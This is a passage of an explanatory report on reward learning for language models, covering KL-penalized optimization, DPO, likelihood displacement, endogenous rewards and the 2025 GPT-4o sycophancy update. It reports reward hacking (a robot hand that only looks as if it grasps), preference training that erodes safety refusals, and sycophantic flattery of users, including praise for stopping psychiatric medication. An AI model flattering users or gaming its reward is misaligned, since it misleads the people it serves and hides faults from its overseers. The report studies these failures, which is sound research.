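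These corrections can go too far, because longer answers are often better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers, whose length can vary without affecting their correctness. An older model rewarded wordiness, while some of the best recent ones penalized it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the recent models therefore chose a correct long answer over an incorrect short one less often, and traces this to developers' efforts to balance length in the training data. A sensible correction would remove the effect of length only between answers that are otherwise equally good, but that requires knowing which answers those are.

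*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent this over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### Training as Bayesian updating

The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(R/β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes what people write. The factor exp(R/β) is the weight of the evidence that a response is good, and the trained model approximates the posterior.

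On this reading, the penalty helps define the goal. Korbak and colleagues argue that without a penalty, the optimal model would always write the single highest-scoring text, which nobody would want even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also note that a method that aims for a similar target distribution without maximizing a reward gets comparable results, which suggests that the training works because it matches that distribution.

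On this reading, training can fail because the reward describes the wrong target or because the model doesn't learn to meet the target. Better optimization fixes only the second problem and makes the first worse.

β also shows how strongly developers trust the reward. The factor exp(R/β) is e^R raised to the power 1/β, so β = 0.05 counts the same evidence 20 times. Suppose the reference model gives a bizarre summary a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all others. At β = 0.35, which Stiennon and colleagues also used, the mistake multiplies the summary's odds by about 300, but the summary is still extremely rare. At β = 0.05, the mistake multiplies the odds by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the summary takes almost all the probability.

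Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers, trained at β = 0.05, ended only 14 to 18 nats from the reference model, while the one whose summaries included pleas for help was about 250 nats away. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on gold scores as stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warned that the result could depend on their settings. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises in proportion to the square root of the divergence, or how developers should choose settings.

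### An estimate that holds near its data

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often various scores agreed with a rater's choice between two summaries by the same model. An uninformative score would agree 50% of the time.

| Score | Summaries by the imitating model | Summaries by the feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater's choice | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
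| ROUGE, word overlap with the reference | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Likelihood under the imitating model | 54.3% | 47.3% |

The imitating model's probabilities were barely informative about the quality of its own summaries and useless for judging better ones. The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did, even for summaries by the model trained to score well on it. Human comparisons therefore added information about quality that the probabilities lacked.

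However, the reward model had trained on such summaries. Its data included more than 14,000 comparisons involving summaries by earlier feedback models, some of which were as far from the reference model as the final feedback model was. The earlier reward model, which failed badly when a summarizer was heavily trained against it, had only about 2,600 such comparisons, all involving a summarizer less than 2 nats from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train a summarizer as heavily against the final reward model, so it might have failed too.

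A reward model estimates how particular raters would choose, and it is reliable only for responses similar to those they compared. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that the reward model has to extrapolate as training moves the language model away from its starting point. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the reward must also be reliable for the outputs that optimization leads the model to produce.

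Developers can extend the reliable range by collecting new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd log k, if α and β stay constant across rounds. New comparisons can't correct mistakes that the raters keep making. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, people judged whether a robotic hand was grasping a ball, and the hand learned only to look as if it was.

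## Reading a reward out of a model's own probabilities

To learn from human choices, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then trained a second model, the summarizer, to score well on it. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty turns a reward into probabilities, but it can also be solved for the reward. Given a trained model and its reference model, we can then calculate which reward would have produced the change.

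### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They wanted a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe without asserting it in half of its answers, a motivation similar to this report's opening example.

Written out in full, the optimum is

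q(y) = q₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where q₀ is the reference model and Z = Σ q₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β log(q(y)/q₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

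r(y) = β log(q(y)/q₀(y))

The implicit reward is positive for responses that training made more probable and negative for those it made less probable. In an example from the first section, a good response had a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, and training at β = 0.5 raised the good response's probability from 10% to 45%. The implicit rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, which differ by 1, as the original rewards did.

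Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for their reward model. Training changes the language model's probabilities until the implicit rewards predict the raters' choices. The model doesn't have to generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward has an equivalent in this form, differing only by a constant for each prompt. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than reinforcement learning and was at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

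### The preferred response can become rarer

The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses lose probability:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rejected response | 1% | 0.05% |
| All other responses | 98% | 99.45% |
| Loss at β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The preferred response is now half as likely as before, but the loss has dropped by 86% because the rejected response's probability fell much further. The lost probability went to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those are good.

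Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After some fine-tuning on the preferred word, they ran DPO on one prompt and recorded the largest fall in that word's probability, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words with another meaning that gained |
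|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |

In the last case, the probability went mostly to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. But when the two words had similar meanings, the probability often went to words that meant the opposite.

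In a simplified example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" the most likely word. A language model scores each word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. Suppose the vectors differ only in how much agreement they express: −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the state toward agreement. A move of one unit multiplies the weights of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by e⁻³, e⁻² and e², and the weights are then rescaled to total 100%. If "No" started at 90% and the others at 5% each, "No" falls to 25%, "Never" falls to 0.5% and "Yes" rises to 75%. The loss still improves, because "No" is now 49 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times. Real vectors have thousands of components, but Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one word long, the words that gain most are those whose vectors point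 in the same direction as the difference between the preferred and rejected words' vectors.

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, and labeled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. On those pairs, DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

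Razin and colleagues propose discarding pairs whose responses are too similar. They measure similarity by adding up the model's internal states over each response and comparing the two sums. This score perfectly ranked subsets of a general preference dataset by severity of displacement, while the number of edits separating the two texts did not predict severity. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs whose responses were least similar prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Because DPO has often improved general instruction following, they think displacement is usually harmless there.

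### Preferred responses often remain less likely

One might expect a model trained on preferences to give preferred responses a higher likelihood than rejected ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call the share of pairs where this happens the ranking accuracy. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. These are the results on one of them, where guessing would score 50%:

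| Model | By likelihood | By average log-probability per token | By likelihood, after perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Length probably explains why likelihood did worse than guessing, since preferred responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers the likelihood.

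The last column is the median over a range of β values, calculated from the formula for the optimum. This formula amplifies majority preferences. At β = 0.1, a 70% majority multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 4,800, enough to reverse many of the reference model's errors.

In practice, training falls far short of this. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and found that it rarely reversed a wrong ranking. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when held-out loss was lowest. It mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

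They trace this to the reference model. If that model gives the rejected response a log-likelihood c higher than the preferred one's, the ranking becomes correct only when the loss for the pair falls to −log [1 / (1 + e^(−βc))]. Suppose the preferred response is 40 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-likelihood by 0.5 nats, so c = 20. At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to fall below 0.13 before the ranking changes. With c = 50, it has to fall below 0.007.

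How much this matters is debatable. Chen and colleagues point out that people sample from the model's probabilities, not from the ratio to the reference model. But a model rarely writes either of the two stored responses word for word. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the share of the model's outputs that a judge preferred both rose early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the outputs got worse. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Still, the result shows that likelihood remains a poor guide to people's preferences after preference training. Most of what the model has learned from raters is in how its probabilities changed, which the implicit reward measures.

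### Implicit and explicit reward models

The implicit reward can therefore serve as a learned evaluator. An explicit reward model, like Stiennon and colleagues', instead uses an added layer to compute a score from the network's internal state. Both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same loss, but earlier studies had found that implicit reward models usually rank new responses less accurately.

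Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, first tested whether implicit reward models perform poorly because they are also generators. In these models, raising a response's reward means raising its probability, which might be a disadvantage if writing correct answers is harder than recognizing them.

They prove that the reward can favor a correct response even when the model is very unlikely to write it. Suppose training raises a correct response's probability from one in a billion to 7.4 in a billion and hardly changes the probabilities of incorrect ones. At β = 1, the correct response's reward is then about 2 points higher than theirs, because the natural log of 7.4 is about 2, but the model will still almost never write it.

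They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses, one a valid cycle and the other not, using the rules of the puzzle to label which was preferred. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But when asked to write cycles, the same model produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

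Razin and colleagues found a better explanation in how the rewards generalize to new wording. They trained both kinds of model on four handwritten responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then paraphrased the responses:

| Responses, on new prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 100% | 1.9% |

Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit reward ranked the paraphrases almost exactly backwards. An explicit reward depends on the model's internal state, which is similar for texts with similar meanings, while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making one expression of agreement more likely takes probability from other words that could have appeared in its place, including its synonyms.

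In more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models were usually more accurate when the responses had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. Implicit reward models did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics and code. The paper's title therefore overstates the problem a little, since an implicit reward is a poor choice mainly when good responses may be worded in unfamiliar ways, as is common in open-ended writing.

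### A reward from next-token prediction alone

DPO's implicit reward still has to be learned from preference comparisons. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, claiming that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward, which the paper calls the endogenous reward.

The argument starts from logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. If s is the text so far and f(s, a) is the logit of token a, then

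q(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ exp f(s, a′)

Reinforcement learning has a rule of the same form. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s plus the value of the situation that follows. An agent that maximizes its reward plus the entropy of its choices takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The value of a situation is then V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

Inverse reinforcement learning observes behavior and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. In the version that Li, Xu and colleagues use, the best Q is the one that maximizes the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over all recorded actions. Under the rule above, Q(s, a) − V(s) is just log q(a | s), the log-probability of the recorded action. The objective is therefore the same as in next-token prediction, and a trained model's logits already solve it. (Google DeepMind researchers had connected the two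 earlier. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote inverse Q-learning as next-token training with an extra regularization term.)

The reward for a token is then its logit minus the value of the text that results, s′:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = log q(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

### Does the empty string win again?

When these rewards are added up over a response, the V(s′) subtracted for one token cancels the V(s) added for the next. Only the ends remain:

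total reward = log q(y) + V(prompt) − V(end)

For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and V is 10 at the prompt, 12 after the first token, 9 after the second and 0 at the end, then the token rewards are −2.69, 2.78 and 8.89. Their sum is 8.98, which is log 0.36 + 10, and it would be the same for any values of V after the first and second tokens.

V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the total reward ranks responses by likelihood if V(end) is the same too. That depends on how the theory defines the end of a response. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that every response has exactly H tokens, with padding after the end token, and they set all Q-values to 0 after the last position. The formula for V then makes V(end) the logarithm of the vocabulary size, not 0 as they assume in the total, but it is still the same for every response. The padding has to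 follow the end token with probability 1, so it adds log 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood, and a padded empty response is as likely as an unpadded one.

The empty-mode problem returns in full under this treatment. For Yoshida and colleagues' Thai headline, the empty string was about 5.4 times as likely as a good translation, so its endogenous reward is 1.7 points higher. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict that 84% of people prefer the empty string to the good translation.

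Using the model's actual value at the end of each response wouldn't be a principled fix for this, because next-token training doesn't determine V. Adding 5 to every logit at some position raises V there by 5 without changing any probability. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards explain the same behavior, so they make claims only about comparisons between responses. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the recovered reward is unique if one takes the solution with the smallest norm. But many other rewards fit the text equally well, and having the smallest norm isn't evidence that a reward is the one the writers had in mind.

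### Assuming that the writers knew best

The theory still limits how wrong the predicted preferences can be. If the model's log-probabilities are within ε of the writers' own for every token in every context, the preference probabilities predicted by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2, where H is the response length in tokens. For a 500-token response, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004, because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1.

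The more important condition is that the writers were optimal. The proof assumes they chose their words as an ideal agent would, given the true reward and some deliberate randomness, so the responses they produce more often have a higher true reward. In the misconception example, where 70% of the text repeats the error, the error's true reward would be 0.85 points higher than the correct answer's. If the empty string were the most common output in translators' data, it would be the best translation by assumption. In effect, the theorem shows that a model that imitates its text well adopts the text's standard, and the proof assumes that standard is correct. That assumption is more plausible for a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations than for text from the web.

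A second theorem bounds how far a policy trained to maximize the endogenous reward falls short of the writers' performance. This bound grows in proportion to H, whereas the bound for the original model grows with H². Li, Xu and colleagues present this as proof that reinforcement learning improves on imitation. However, both bounds are upper limits, and a smaller upper limit on error doesn't mean the actual error is smaller. The policy in the theorem also has no KL penalty, so it always writes the original model's most likely response, even if that response is empty.

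### What the experiments scored

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where an evaluator has to pick the better of two responses. The table compares it with asking the same model whether each response is good, and with Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences:

| Evaluator | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Reported average |
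|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Asking the same model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |

(The averages don't all match the four subjects because they are taken over three levels of difficulty.) The endogenous reward matched a trained reward model without using any comparisons, but its advantage comes entirely from chat. In mathematics and code, where correctness matters most, it was only slightly better than guessing. The model was also instruction-tuned, so part of its standard may come from that training rather than from predicting ordinary text.

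More importantly, the score in these experiments differed from the total reward in the theory because Li, Xu and colleagues gave each successive token's reward less weight. In most experiments the weight fell by 5% per token, so the first 45 tokens carried about 90% of the total weight. On RM-Bench it fell by 7% per token until it reached 0.03, around the 50th token.

These weights limit the penalty for length. Because they shrink by 5% per token, even an endless response is penalized only as much as 20 average tokens would be at full weight. But the values in the middle no longer cancel, so the score depends on V at every position. Next-token training doesn't determine V, and the proofs don't cover the weighted score. The results are evidence that some function of an instruction-tuned model's logits predicts preferences, but they aren't evidence that its likelihoods do.

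Instructions in the prompt can also change the standard by which the endogenous reward judges responses. On preference data from four fields, it picked the better academic response 76.9% of the time when the prompt described an academic setting, but only 32.0% when the prompt described literature and art. This flexibility could be useful, but it means that whoever writes the prompt partly decides what counts as a good response.

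After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems with the endogenous reward, its average over five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and its MATH-500 score rose from 63.0% to 67.4%. The trained model's MATH-500 score was no higher than the untrained model's in the earlier low-temperature tests, and the experiment included no comparison with random rewards.

### Subtracting a less-trained model

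Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, derived the same link between fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning independently, and they directly address the bias of summed log-probabilities toward short outputs. Their solution is to save a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning and reward each token with

log q(a | s) − log q_half(a | s)

This reward has the same form as DPO's implicit reward with β = 1, but it measures a change learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Suppose a good 100-token answer's average log-probability per token rises from −0.55 under the halfway copy to −0.50 under the final model, while an empty answer's total log-probability falls from −7 to −8. The empty answer still has the higher total log-probability under the final model (−8 versus −50), but the good answer has the higher difference between the models (5 versus −1).

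The effect on training was large. These are the win rates against the fine-tuned model on one set of instructions, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Log-probability alone | Minus the halfway copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.1 | 58.9 |

Across three sets of instructions and four models, training on log-probability alone made the model worse in 11 of 12 cases, while subtracting the copy's log-probability improved it in all 12. Li, Vu and colleagues also found their method worked best without shrinking weights. Pan and colleagues describe a method, DICE, that corrects for length more directly by adding a length penalty to DPO's implicit reward.

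Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the direct reward for stopping early, but still favors predictable text. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried such an average on creative and professional writing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing, then rewarded it with the fine-tuned model's average log-probability. The model's score on a test of long-form writing rose from 83.1 to 84.5, but its outputs became more formulaic. Three model judges also picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts, and the average reward was slightly lower for those sentences (−1.11) than for ordinary ones (−1.08).

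Wang and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely, and they made the bonus smaller for tokens that were already nearly certain. The best sentences then scored −0.80 and ordinary ones −0.93, and the writing score rose to 86.3. Models also graded the writing, so the improvement may partly reflect what those models tend to score highly.

Using the bonus without the log-probability lowered the writing score to 76.2, well below the fine-tuned model's score. This seems to conflict with Li, Vu and colleagues' success with a difference alone. It may be because Wang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the model before any fine-tuning, and Li, Vu and colleagues had found that a copy from too early in training made a poor baseline. In both methods, the reward is higher for whatever fine-tuning taught the model, so the people who chose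 the demonstrations decided what counts as good writing.

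## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Developers can also collect judgments from the people who use a finished model. ChatGPT users can mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them.

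OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

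### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and didn't report removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings reward contributed.

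A small shift in weights can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' thumbs score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

At w = 0.3 the candid answer scores 0.1 higher than the flattering one, and at w = 0.4 it scores 0.2 lower. Under a KL penalty of β = 0.05, setting w to 0.3 multiplies the odds of the candid answer by about 7, and setting it to 0.4 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 55.

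Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a cruder signal than the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Their raters had detailed instructions and judged summaries of strangers' posts, whereas ChatGPT users judge responses to their own questions, plans or poems without any instructions.

### The checks before release

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on the update before releasing it.

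OpenAI's offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, rather than with ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion on a business plan.

The next check was an A/B test. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired responses and their usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had trained the update on the same kind of signal. Choosing translations with METEOR and then grading them with METEOR creates a similar problem.

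Expert testers also spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy trial users against a few testers' impressions. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

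OpenAI's release process didn't yet include a test for sycophancy, though its researchers were working on related problems. A suitable test had existed for 18 months. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, then asked again after adding a remark such as "I really like the poem". The poem is the same both times, so consistently warmer feedback after the remark is a fault, and nobody has to know how good the poem is to detect it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests a version that anyone can try by asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer and then, separately, whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times.

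### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

To find out whether human feedback could be responsible, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They then scored different replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also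 usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary sycophantic reply would win, because the researchers used another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors show that people can fail to recognize a well-argued falsehood even when it doesn't flatter them.

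Optimizing against a reward model doesn't reliably remove sycophantic replies. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had a reward model choose the best one. About 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth. Earlier training must have contributed to sycophancy along with human feedback, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

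Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how much of the blame belongs to preference data. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, and they found that much of the preference for agreement occurs in such cases. They used a model to grade how agreeable the responses were in three datasets of human choices. The table shows how the preferred response compared with the alternative:

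| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public site that ranks models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets. Training can greatly amplify a modest majority like this, as in the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred one response.

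The datasets also differ in the case that matters most, when a user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships. There, Chatbot Arena had a 23.4-point gap in favor of agreeable responses, while Community Alignment had a 2.3-point gap against them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since its raters are users judging replies to their own prompts.

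### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest".

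This experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of disapproval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these qualities a user liked.

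Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy more directly. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, one of three sets of instructions or none at all. They first measured how often it ended up with the right answer after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and rated it on five-point scales. The ratings here are relative to the version told to put accuracy first:

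| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive, criticize gently | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree even at the cost of accuracy | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, so the differences in accuracy come from how often each version gave in to the user. Ratings barely distinguished a model that usually gave in from one that almost always did. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the raters never saw the accuracy test and the accurate version may have had a colder tone.

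Other experiments suggest that users often don't notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners debugged machine-learning programs with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions and made their results worse, yet most of them didn't notice the sycophancy. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). They warn of both a "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

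Blindness matters because approval can track correctness only as far as raters can detect errors. Suppose people compare a correct answer with a flattering wrong one. With probability d they spot the error and choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose the flattering answer with probability f. The wrong answer then wins with probability

(1 − d) × f

If f is 0.8, people have to spot more than 37.5% of errors for the correct answer to win most comparisons. If they spot only 30%, the wrong answer wins 56% of the time. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it only measures that 56% more precisely. When users can easily see a mistake, such as a program that won't run, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be a good reward.

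### Fixing the weights and testing for flattery

OpenAI's account implies, in reply to all this, that the rewards were weighted wrongly and a test would have caught the problem. On this view, user ratings are a useful reward as long as other rewards keep them in check, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

There is good evidence for this reply, since sycophancy does respond to deliberate effort. In the first row of Naveed and Fain's table, changing the instructions alone raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, compared with 5.2 and 4 for two GPT-5 models from later in 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

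OpenAI also changed how it decides on releases. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let some users try models early and comment on them. Behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when A/B test results look good.

But a test detects only the kinds of flattery it measures. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini still took the user's side on 72% to 80% of opinion questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would average 50%. When a user's liking for a piece of work made a difference to the model's feedback, the feedback was warmer 94.7% of the time. The version told to agree at all costs gave warmer feedback slightly less often, but it was far worse at defending correct answers.

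Someone also has to decide how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should count, and a trial that measures approval can't settle that. OpenAI's standard for the decision is its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had written down this standard before the update but hadn't built a test for sycophancy.

Later experiments cast doubt on two of the remedies in OpenAI's first account. One was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating its conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). Long-term measurement could therefore help, but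 only if it covers more than people's opinion of the chatbot.

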